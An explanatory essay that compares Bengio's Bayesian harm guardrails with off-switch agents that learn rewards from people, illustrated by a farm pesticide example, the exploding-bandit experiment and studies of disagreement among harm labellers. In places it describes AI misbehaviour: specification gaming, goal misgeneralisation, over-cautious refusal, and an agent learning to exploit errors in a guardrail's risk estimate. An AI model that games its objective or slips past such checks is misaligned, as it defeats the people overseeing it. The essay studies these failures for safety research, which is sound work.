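# Where the definition of harm comes from: Bayesian guardrails compared with agents that learn rewards from people

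## What does a machine have to be told before it can avoid harm?

An AI system that acts in the world needs some way to rank outcomes. The rules of chess tell a chess program that a win is better than a draw. Most of what people care about has no rulebook, so somebody has to convey it to the machine. The machine then works from what that person conveyed, which may not be what they meant. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of telling a machine what people want or want to avoid, so that it pursues or blocks what they meant it to.

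*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes developers giving a very capable AI the objective "reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases". Eliminating all life would meet this objective perfectly, because nothing would be left to get sick. The developers left out a condition so obvious that nobody thought to write it down. Adding "and keep the patients alive" would rule out that solution, but the AI could still meet the objective by locking every patient in a sterile room for life.

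Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a specification foolproof by adding clauses, because it might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. Law has the same weakness. A corporation with enough lawyers can avoid tax in ways that follow the letter of the tax code but ignore its spirit. The problem also gets worse as systems become more capable. A weak system told to eliminate disease would probably recommend vaccines, because it would be unable to eliminate all life instead. A system that can search through more plans will find more that satisfy the wording of an objective but defeat its purpose.

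A machine can also go wrong when its objective was specified correctly. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past the coin to the end. This failure, usually called goal misgeneralisation, calls for better training. Even perfect training would not solve the specification problem, because the machine would learn exactly the objective people gave it, including any mistakes in how they expressed it.

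A *normative input* is anything a person must supply that makes the machine count one outcome as worse than another. It can be a written definition of harm, a label on a past accident, an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they value, or a number. The rule "block anything with more than a 1% chance of poisoning someone" contains two normative inputs: that poisoning is bad, and that 1% is the right threshold. A design can drop one input and rely more on another, so it is useful to look for all of them.

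### The pesticide example

An AI agent that manages a farm might propose to spray a new pesticide on a field upstream of a village well. Spraying would give the farmer a better crop. The villagers drink from the well, which has a sensor that records contamination. Bees forage in the field, but nothing on the farm measures what happens to them. Only the farmer can currently stop the agent.

Nobody knows for certain whether the chemical will reach the well. The standard way to reason about this kind of uncertainty is Bayesian inference, which starts from a set of *theories*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations. Real systems would have to handle an enormous number of theories, but two are enough to show the procedure. One theory is that the ground between the field and the well is clay, which mostly holds the chemical back, and the other is that it is gravel,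 which mostly lets the chemical through.

The *prior* is the probability that each theory gets before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the geological map suggests clay, and puts it at 90% against 10% for gravel. The *likelihood* is how probable the data would be if a given theory were true. Suppose the farmer once sprayed an older product on the same field, and the sensor recorded contamination afterwards. On the clay theory that had a 5% chance of happening, and on the gravel theory 60%. The *posterior* is the probability of each theory once the data are in. To get it, multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale so that the results add up to 100%:

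- clay: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, which rescales to about 43%
- gravel: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060, which rescales to about 57%

The figures are made up, but the method of calculation is real. One sensor reading has changed gravel from unlikely to more likely than clay. Clay is still possible, so a careful forecast uses both. If the new product moves through soil like the old one, the chance that the next spraying contaminates the well is 0.57 × 60% plus 0.43 × 5%, or about 36%.

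In an early blog post, *AI Scientists*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind one of the two designs below, argues for considering several theories at once. He writes that almost any dataset is compatible with many theories, only one of which is correct, and that they can predict very different results from the same action. A system that has settled on one of them may be confident and wrong. The posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data, also favours simpler theories among those that explain the data well, a form of Occam's razor. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a realistic set of theories, so Bengio proposes training large neural networks to approximate it.

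### Facts and values

The 36% is the probability that a chemical gets into the well water. The calculation doesn't determine whether that is harmful. The same steps would give the probability of rain getting into the well, which nobody would try to prevent.

Uncertainty about facts concerns what has happened or will happen, and better evidence reduces it. A second sensor or a test hole, for example, makes it easier to tell whether the ground is clay or gravel. Uncertainty about values concerns which outcomes are worse than others. Two villagers can accept every figure in a laboratory report and still disagree about whether a trace of pesticide in their water, too small to make anyone ill, has harmed them. Another sensor won't settle the disagreement, because one villager doesn't mind the trace and the other objects that nobody asked her before putting pesticide in her water.

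Many apparent disagreements about values are really about facts. Whether drinking the trace for ten years would make a child ill is a question for toxicologists. But even with their answer, somebody still has to decide how much extra crop would justify a given risk of illness, and whether a dead hive matters in itself or only because the farmer loses a pollinator.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, designs predictive AI on the principle that scientific theories aspire to describe what is, rather than prescribe what ought to be. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this applies to training data. If someone wrote "torture is wrong", the data would record that this person asserted it. Whether she asserted it is a matter of fact, even for philosophers who think that moral claims are neither true nor false. Bengio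 and colleagues acknowledge that, if there is a moral truth, their system is not guaranteed to converge on it.

Some of the value questions can be turned into questions that evidence can help answer, and both of the designs below do this in some form. For example, a designer can replace "does a trace in the well count as harm?" with "would the villagers count it as harm?" Evidence about the second question includes what the villagers have said, what they complained about last time, and what they pay to avoid. Bengio suggests that a system's model of the world could include harm as a particular person interprets it, along with a society's norms and laws. However, the farmer and the villagers may well give different answers, and there is no way to ask the bees.

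### Two designs

The first design is a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each action or answer and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a Bayesian version, in which harm is a yes-or-no variable and each theory implies some probability of harm. The guardrail takes particular account of plausible theories that imply a high probability of harm, even if they are not the most probable, and under certain conditions this gives an upper bound on the true risk. LawZero's proposed system, *Scientist AI*, would make the check more reliable. Its central component, the *Predictor*, estimates whether statements are true, and its developers aim to train it to have no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares it to a scientist who reports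 the best explanations, whereas an agent would try to change the world to achieve its goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch is deployed. All this is still a research programme, which the Canadian and German governments are paying LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars to develop, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

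People have to give the guardrail either a harm predicate or harm labels. A *harm predicate* is a yes-or-no variable for whether an outcome counts as harm, and it can be a sentence in ordinary language, such as "the spraying contaminates the well". *Harm labels* are recorded judgements or measurements of whether particular past cases were harmful, from which the machine must infer what the harmful cases have in common. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call the choice of the harmful event a normative decision that people should make. The words may be ambiguous (does one molecule contaminate a well?), so the 2025 proposal has the guardrail consider every plausible reading of the rule. People also choose the threshold. Aviation uses such a threshold, keeping catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. On the farm, a threshold of 1% would block the spraying, because 36%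 is far above it, provided that the predicate describes contamination of the well. If the predicate mentions only the well, the bees don't affect the result.

The *off-switch agent* is given no definition of harm. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) assume that a person cannot correctly write down what she values. Their robot works for her benefit but is unsure how good or bad its proposed action would be for her. It can act at once, announce the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is scored as zero, neither gain nor loss. If it waits, her decision is evidence about the action's value to her. A person who stops the robot probably expects the action to leave her worse off, whereas a lightning strike that disables it carries no such information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always stops bad actions and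 always allows good ones, the robot never does worse by waiting.

The agent on this farm would tell the farmer that it proposes to spray, and the farmer would let it or stop it with a switch. People supply behaviour, from which the agent builds a *learned reward*, an estimate of what a person values, inferred from what the person does, chooses or permits. But the farmer may press the switch because the spray is dangerous, because he misread the message, or because he leaned on the switch by accident. To infer from the press what he values, the agent needs a *human model*, an assumed link between what a person values and how the person behaves, including the person's errors. The human model is also a normative input by the definition above, since a different model would give a different estimate of what is good for the farmer from the same press.

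Both designs replace a single fixed objective with a range of possible ones. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has long argued that AI systems should be uncertain about human preferences and therefore act conservatively, and Bengio describes that proposal before presenting his own. When the range of possibilities is wide, a guardrail refuses the action, whereas an off-switch agent asks a person whether to proceed.

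### What "escaping" the problem could mean

Escaping the specification problem could mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. Both lines of work can easily give the impression that the problem has gone. Bengio wrote that there may be a path to useful AI systems that "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment", alignment being the task of making an AI's aims match people's. He had in mind systems that only propose theories and never act, which does not describe a guardrail on a working farm agent. Designers of robots that learn rewards from people begin by conceding that nobody can write down their values, which can make it sound as if the robots don't need anyone to.

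1. The machine needs no normative input. People give it facts, or simply go about their lives where it can observe them, and it avoids harm without anyone having supplied something that makes one outcome count as worse than another.

2. The machine needs less normative input. People still have to supply some, but a few dozen labelled cases might replace a thick code of pesticide rules, or a working off switch might replace the labelled cases.

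3. The machine needs as much normative input as before, but in a form that people can check and correct more easily. A threshold that the village council can read and lower is easier to argue about than a preference buried somewhere in a trained network.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that no normative input is necessary. If all the facts about the soil, chemical and villagers stay the same, but changing one definition, label, threshold or assumption about human choice makes the agent spray where it previously did not, then that item was a normative input.

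The claim that a machine needs to be told less is harder to test, because it requires a way to measure how much people have supplied, and length is a poor measure. The rule "Never poison anyone" is shorter than a thousand labelled cases but leaves the machine far more to work out. An assumption that the farmer always stops bad actions takes one line, yet the agent's whole interpretation of his behaviour depends on it.

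To test whether a system can be checked and corrected, suppose its designers forgot to account for harm to bees. The system passes if a beekeeper who has never met the designers could discover the omission before the spraying starts, and the farmer could fix it that afternoon without retraining the system. A design might pass this test and still demand more work from people than a plain written rule would.

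## How does a Bayesian guardrail decide that an action is too risky?

Suppose the village council ends the argument about traces of pesticide by defining harm as the well exceeding the legal limit. The guardrail then only has to estimate a factual matter, the probability that the spraying will push the well over that limit.

In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues introduce their approach by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, but only one member is right, and nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' estimates of how dangerous an action is, but the correct member may be outnumbered, and the committee could then approve a dangerous action. A more careful committee would adopt its most pessimistic member's estimate. The correct member's estimate can't be higher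 than that, so the true risk can't be either.

If a guardrail rejected an action whenever any theory predicted harm, it would never approve anything once it considered enough theories, because at least one would always predict disaster. Theories also differ in how plausible they are. Bengio and colleagues therefore take each theory's posterior probability into account, and their paper offers two rules for deciding how much support a theory needs before its prediction of harm counts.

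The paper represents harm with a yes-or-no variable H, where H = 1 means harm. The probability a theory gives to H = 1 depends on the context, which is the present situation plus the proposed action. On the farm, a theory about the ground gives a probability for each pesticide concentration the well might reach, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities for concentrations above the legal limit. The *true theory* is the one that generates the data. Which theory is true is unknown, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory to compare with its threshold.

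### Three theories about the ground

Suppose the agent has sensor readings and three theories about what lies between the field and the well. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Ground | Posterior | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Silt | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Gravel | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |

The products add up to 0.10, which is the average risk. With a threshold of 0.15, a guardrail that used the average would let the agent spray. This threshold is much laxer than the 1% used earlier, but it is one at which the rules give different results. The risk isn't close to 10% under any of the theories. Spraying is fairly safe if the ground is clay or silt, but if it is gravel, the well will very probably go over the limit.

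### A rule for independent data

The simpler rule, Proposition 3.3 in the paper, finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. Gravel has the largest product, so the bound is 0.85 and the guardrail blocks the spraying. (The bound isn't 0.085, because the product only serves to pick the theory.)

The proof requires independent data, meaning that every observation comes from the same unchanging source and is unaffected by earlier observations. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that, with enough such data, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so from some point on it is larger than any other theory's. Suppose the true theory then has a posterior of 0.6 and a chance of harm of 0.3, so their product is 0.18. Every other theory has a posterior below 0.6, so it can only match that product if its chance of harm is above 0.3. The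 theory with the largest product therefore has a chance of harm at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem's guarantee holds only from some point on, and the theorem doesn't specify when that is. Suppose the ground is gravel, but a run of misleading readings has cut gravel's posterior to 0.005, with clay at 0.795 and silt still at 0.20. Silt now has the largest product, and the rule gives a bound of 0.04 when the true risk is 0.85.

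How long this can last depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. With the earlier figures of a 60% chance of a contaminated reading on gravel and 5% on clay, each reading typically triples the odds of gravel against clay if the ground is gravel. If the figures were 60% and 55%, each reading would typically raise those odds by only half a percent, and it would take about 270 readings to overcome odds of 4 to 1 against gravel.

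Independent data are also hard to get. As an agent learns, it changes what it does, which changes what it observes. A farm agent that stops spraying after one bad reading also stops collecting evidence about spraying. Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic and prefer weaker assumptions for safety-critical decisions.

### A rule for data that depend on the agent

Their other rule, Proposition 4.5, makes a shortlist of credible theories and uses the highest chance of harm under any of them as the bound. The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. α is a number between 0 and 1, and lowering it makes it easier for a theory to qualify.

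Clay, the most probable theory, is always on the shortlist. At α = 0.15, the threshold for silt is 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135. Silt's probability is 0.20, so it is on the shortlist too. The threshold for gravel is 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.15, but its probability is only 0.10, so it is excluded. That leaves silt as the worst theory on the shortlist, and the bound is 0.04. At α = 0.05, the threshold for gravel is only 0.05, so gravel stays on the shortlist and the bound is 0.85.

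| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision at a threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.10 | Allow |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.85 | Block |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.15 | 0.04 | Allow |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.05 | 0.85 | Block |

At α = 0.15, a rule designed for caution gives a lower estimate than the plain average. Dropping gravel from the shortlist removes its influence completely, whereas the average still gives it a weight of one tenth. So the rule is only careful when α is small, and the theorem shows how small it has to be. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − α/prior, where the prior is that of the true theory. If the ground is gravel, and gravel had a prior of 0.2, this works out as follows:

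- α = 0.15 gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.15/0.2 = 25%
- α = 0.05 gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 75%
- a guarantee of 99% requires α to be 0.002

These percentages are shares of possible histories, which are the different series of sensor readings the same gravel field could produce. With α = 0.05, in at least 75% of histories the bound never drops below the true risk, however long the series gets and whatever action the agent proposes. With α = 0.15, the guardrail in the example approves a spraying that has an 85% chance of contaminating the well. This is consistent with the theorem, which at that α allows the bound to drop below the true risk in up to 75% of histories.

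α is hard to choose because the formula contains the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. The best a designer can do is decide the lowest prior a theory can have and still be covered by the guardrail, then make α small enough for a theory with that prior.

### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The guarantee works because data from the true theory can count against it by bad luck, but seldom by very much.

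Gravel has a prior of 0.2 and the same 60% chance of a contaminated reading, against 5% for both clay and silt. If the ground is gravel, the reading is contaminated 60% of the time, and gravel's posterior rises to 0.75. The other 40% of the time the reading is clean, and the posterior falls to about 0.095. The reciprocal of the posterior (1 divided by the posterior) starts at 5 and moves to either 1.33 or 10.5. Its average after the reading is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 5, the same as before. Bengio and colleagues prove that this average never rises, whatever the theories or data.

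A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average can't often become very large. They compare the reciprocal of gravel's posterior to a share price. If a share had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its purchase price, an investor could buy it, wait for that price and make an expected profit, which is impossible if the expected price never rises. So gravel's posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 0.02, a tenth of its prior. The posterior of 0.10 in the example is half of gravel's prior, and a fall of that size can happen in up to half of all histories.

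Proposition 4.4 applies this to the shortlist. An α of 0.05 is a quarter of gravel's prior, so gravel's posterior falls below α in at most 25% of histories. In the rest, its posterior is high enough to put it on the shortlist, whatever its rank. While the true theory is on the shortlist, the highest chance of harm given by any theory on it is at least the true chance (Proposition 4.5).

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no shortlist. It divides the largest product by the true theory's prior and by the failure rate that the designer accepts. For the farm, with a failure rate of 25%, the bound is 0.085 / (0.2 × 0.25) = 1.7. This is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, which is why the guardrail uses a shortlist.

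Bad luck at the start can also have a permanent effect. In one example from the paper, a rival theory predicts the first observation with certainty, the true theory gives it a low probability, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory becomes less probable relative to its rival, and no later data will reverse this.

### The exploding bandit

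Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulation of a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. This one has 10 options, called arms. The agent can see which of 10 features each arm has. Some features are worth one point and the rest nothing, but the agent doesn't know which are which. An arm's average payout is the number of valuable features it has, and random noise typically moves each payout up or down by about a point. The agent has 1,024 theories, one for each possible set of valuable features, all with the same prior. That is few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

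An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early if a payout exceeds a limit, E, which makes the bandit explode. The researchers set E close to the average payout of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm that pays E on average causes an explosion half the time, and pulling one that pays two points less causes an explosion about 2% of the time. The researchers had in mind a user whose pursuit of something like profit conflicts with safety.

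Bengio and colleagues define harm in this experiment as a reward greater than E. Under any of the 1,024 theories, this definition gives an exact chance of harm for every arm. The guardrail never has to learn what an explosion is or whether explosions are bad. The experiment therefore tests how the rules perform under uncertainty about facts after a person has defined harm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using various thresholds. Two applied Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. Another used the average risk over all the theories. The last, called the cheating guardrail, was given the identities of the valuable features and used the true risk. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

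The cheating guardrail knew the exact risk of every arm. With a strict threshold, almost no episodes ended in an explosion, but with a threshold of 0.1, many still did. The threshold applies to one choice at a time, and taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at strict thresholds, but it allowed many at looser ones. It generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

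The results for Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the shortlist contained so many theories that nearly every arm was dangerous according to at least one of them. The guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and very little reward. A looser threshold didn't help much, because the estimates were far above the true risk. When α was close to 1, the shortlist shrank to little more than the most probable theory. The guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Up to a point the extra risk increased the reward, but at a threshold of 0.1 the explosions came so early that they began to reduce it. Proposition 3.3, whose assumptions don't hold in this bandit, was about as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α.

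For values of α in the middle, Proposition 4.5 did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, sometimes the other way round. That is disappointing, because it is much harder to calculate. The theorem also gives no guarantee for these values, since each theory has a prior of 1/1,024 and 1 − α/prior is above zero only if α is below about 0.001.

Caution probably reduces reward more in this bandit than it would in many real settings, because the researchers tied danger to reward. If a farm could buy a harmless pesticide for the same price as a dangerous one, it would lose almost nothing by refusing the dangerous one.

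In a further test, the agent chose arms at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers compared the estimates from Proposition 4.5 with the true risks. With a large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so judging the guardrail by that record would miss its failure on the actions it was meant to stop.

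### What changed in the 2026 version

As the 93% figure illustrates, a series of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. In the 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues set one limit for each answer that the system releases and another for the whole period of use. They point out that meeting the limit for each answer doesn't guarantee meeting the overall limit, and they leave open how to divide the overall limit among individual decisions.

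The newer guardrail also compares acting with not acting, and blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) too much compared with withholding it. If a neighbour's runoff already gives the farm's well an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, spraying that raises the chance to 10% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If the chance was 0.1% to begin with, raising it to 10% multiplies the odds by 111. The 2024 rules would treat both cases alike. The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say a different threshold is necessary where it isn't.

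The newer guardrail no longer searches for a pessimistic theory. It uses the Predictor's single estimate, which approximates the average over all theories, so the caution has to come from a low threshold. If the Predictor's estimates could be off by 0.03, a guardrail meant to stop risks of 0.15 should block any action with an estimated risk above 0.12. But a margin for calculation errors doesn't help if the correct average is itself misleading, as it would be on a gravel field where gravel has a low posterior.

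### What if none of the theories is true?

The 2024 bounds assume that the true theory is among those the agent considers and that its prior probability is above zero. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes this as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior".

Suppose the ground is cracked limestone, which holds the pesticide back in dry weather but lets it straight through after heavy rain. None of the three hypotheses (clay, silt and gravel) describes this behavior. If every reading comes from a dry summer, clay fits best, and each additional month of dry readings moves its posterior closer to 1. The guardrail then puts the risk at 1% just before the first storm.

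*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical post from 2026, argues that for a system working in open-ended settings, checking this assumption amounts to solving the original safety problem. Somebody would have to verify that one of the agent's theories correctly describes every detail of the world relevant to harm. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, so it has no authority beyond its argument. The argument is partly right, because nobody can check whether the theories cover a possibility such as cracked limestone without first thinking of it.

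The post goes too far when it claims that the bound has no fallback. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on whichever theories come closest to the truth in predicting the data. But a theory can predict the data well and still be badly wrong about harm, as clay is in a dry summer. They also don't extend the fallback to the harm bounds, or to data that depend on the agent.

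The posterior also doesn't have to settle on one theory. In another of their examples, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. If the bias is 60 to 40, each head multiplies the odds of the heads theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads would be unremarkable, but it would put the odds at about 58 to 1 in favour of the heads theory. Later the tails theory will be just as far ahead, and the lead will keep changing forever. If one theory implied that an action was safe and the other that it was dangerous, a guardrail could alternate between confident approval and confident refusal, even though both theories are false.

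### The price of including more theories

A better reply to the circularity objection is that a designer could include the true theory without recognising it, by including every theory that a computer program can express. The cracked-limestone theory would then be included, even if nobody had thought of it.

But spreading the prior over so many theories leaves very little for each, and the preference for simpler theories leaves even less for complicated ones. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest measuring simplicity by the length of a theory's description. If every extra bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 30 bits to describe starts with a prior of about one in a billion. The guarantee for that theory is empty unless α is even smaller. With α that small, almost any theory that the data haven't practically ruled out makes the shortlist, and a single one that gives a high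 probability of harm is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and they list limiting this over-caution as an open problem. A guardrail with a set of theories broad enough to be safe will probably behave like the bandit with α near 0, which rarely exploded but also rarely earned anything.

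Breadth also makes the calculation much harder. The bandit had 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to go through them all. For realistic sets, neural networks would have to approximate the posterior, and the researchers warn that finding the shortlist is much harder still. Bengio expects more computing power to bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, which would make the guardrail safer as AI gets more powerful. He also asks how to make sure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The co-author who presented the paper by Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, expected readers to object that getting such a Bayesian system is the hard part, and agreed. They described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which is more modest than a proof of safety.

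Using partial explanations instead of complete theories could ease both problems. A farmer can have reason to worry about a storm without a model of the whole valley, as long as there is a plausible way for rain to carry the pesticide through cracks in the rock. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that work with such explanations, which might remove the need for one theory that gets everything right, but they haven't derived any yet.

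To counter over-caution, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea for an agent with a very broad prior of the kind described above. When the agent's uncertainty indicates that pursuing its objective is risky, it hands control to a trusted mentor instead of refusing to act. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. It also proves that, while pursuing its objective, the agent won't cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. This second guarantee requires a mentor who avoids harm, but not a definition of harm. If the farmer is the mentor and he contaminates the well even once, the guarantee no longer covers contaminating the well. Approximating such an agent on a real computer is still future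 work.

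## Who tells the guardrail what counts as harm?

Every rule for estimating risk starts from H, the yes-or-no variable for harm. On the farm, the village council supplied H, but most harms don't come with a legal limit. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that the developer doesn't have to write down a safety constraint, and that the only requirement is a process that generates data with information about harm, which they leave to future work. Later they assume that somebody has already specified the notion of harm, possibly in ordinary language, which seems to contradict their earlier statement.

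The assumption comes from a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The framework divides a system into a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. Bengio and colleagues were working on the verifier, so they took the specification as given.

The statements are compatible because the proofs only need each theory to give a probability of harm for any proposed action. A developer needs either a written definition of harm, so that each theory can predict how likely an action is to meet it, or data that record which past cases were harmful. Either way, people decide what counts as harm. They choose the words of the definition, or they choose how harm is recorded, which means choosing a sensor, its location and the reading that counts as harmful,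 or choosing who will label the cases and what question they will answer.

### A formula over outcomes

The simplest option in the 2024 paper is a fixed formula that gives each possible outcome a probability of being harmful. Each theory then implies a risk for each action:

P(harm | action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | action) × P(harm | outcome)

P(outcome | action) is a factual forecast that evidence can improve, while P(harm | outcome) is the value judgement and never changes here. The bandit experiment used a formula of this kind when it counted any reward above E as harm. The council also uses one, with P(harm | outcome) set to 1 if the well exceeds the legal limit and 0 if it doesn't.

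Suppose a beekeeper persuades the council that the death of a hive is harm too. Based on trials elsewhere, the new pesticide has a 0.5 chance of killing a hive, whatever lies underground. If the hive's survival is independent of what happens to the well, the chance of at least one of these harms is about 0.5 on clay or silt and 0.9 on gravel, but the posteriors stay the same.

| Ground | Posterior | Chance of harm (well only) | Chance of harm (well or hive) |
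|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Silt | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Gravel | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Average risk | | 0.10 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the averaging guardrail now blocks the spraying, which it allowed when only harm to the well counted. The more pessimistic rules also block it. Their decision could previously depend on how many theories were on the shortlist, but the chance of harm is now at least 0.5 under every theory, so they block the spraying regardless of the shortlist's length.

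The added clause also changes which evidence is worth collecting. Gravel contributed 0.085 of the original risk of 0.10, so a test hole that proved the ground was clay would have cut the risk to 0.01. With the hive included, the same test hole would only cut it from 0.54 to 0.5, and no other evidence about the soil would get the spraying approved either.

The council must also choose how much damage counts as harm. Any spraying probably kills a few bees, and if a single dead bee counted, the guardrail would have to stop the farmer from mowing the field, so the council sets the cut-off at a whole hive. Because H is only yes or no, a dead hive and a poisoned village count equally against the same threshold. A council that would accept a 20% risk to the hive but only a 1% risk to the well needs two predicates and two thresholds.

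### Harm as a recorded fact

The agent could also observe harm directly. On the farm, H would be 1 whenever the sensor in the well showed a concentration above the limit. Each record would then also be evidence about the ground, since a reading above the limit makes gravel more likely.

However, the record covers only what the sensor measures. Nothing on the farm registers a dead hive, so H would stay at 0 on the day the bees died, and the estimated risk of spraying would go back to 0.10. To find this omission, the beekeeper would have to know what equipment the farmer had installed, whereas she could find an omission in a written rule by reading it.

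Many harms have no sensor at all, and for those the record has to come from people.

### Labels from people who disagree

Bengio and colleagues call it impractical to label large numbers of examples by hand. *DICES Dataset* (2023) gives an idea of the work involved. A deliberately diverse pool of raters gave more than 2.5 million safety ratings, but these cover only 1,340 conversations with AI systems, or about 1,900 ratings per conversation.

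Even with unlimited money, the labels would depend on who gave them. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges with language models. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. A guardrail trained on the first person's labels would learn that harm is over 50% more common than if it were trained on the second person's.

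A high rate of agreement can hide this. The two annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) labeled 27,819 requests and candidate answers "allow", "warn", "review" or "refuse", and they agreed on 85.5%. But both chose "allow" for 15,344 of the 27,819. People build guardrails for cases like the other 12,475, in which at least one annotator saw a reason for caution. The two chose the same label for only 68% of those.

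*Paved with True Intents* (2026) examines 225 borderline prompts, chosen from those that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. When the ratings were reduced to harmful or safe, agreement between raters was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed most on the clear-cut prompts. When they differed on the original four-point scale, it was typically by one step.

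Some disagreement between annotators is error. According to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), when a conversation fit several categories, annotators tended to pick just one, such as financial harm, and forget that it was also a non-violent crime. Better training would help with such errors, but not with differences in values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographic groups do. Its own analysis finds that culture matters even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

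Adding raters averages out careless mistakes. If the disagreement is sincere, more raters only give a more precise count of how many people are on each side. *DICES Dataset* says that distinguishing sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

Somebody also has to combine divided labels into a single H. Suppose the spraying has a 0.9 chance of leaving a trace below the legal limit, and two of five villagers consider such a trace harmful. Leaving the other harms aside, there are at least three ways to count their answers:

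- if the majority decides, the trace isn't harm, and the risk is 0
- if one objection is enough, the risk is 0.9
- if P(harm | outcome) is the share of villagers who object, the risk is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Given the same answers from the villagers, majority rule lets the agent spray at a threshold of 0.15, while the other methods block it.

### A language model as the judge

A language model could judge the predicted outcomes instead. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility for cases where the data contain no record of harm. A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people want and forbid, and could use that to specify what counts as harm, though the researchers add that it might be unreliable.

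A model's judgement isn't neutral between people who disagree. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* also had a language model label the 1,050 exchanges. The model marked 163 as harmful, and its labels matched those of the person who had marked 161 more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. A developer who used this model as a judge would largely adopt that person's idea of harm, perhaps without knowing about the other person's.

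The choice of model also affects the labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples. Even models from the same family disagreed with each other.

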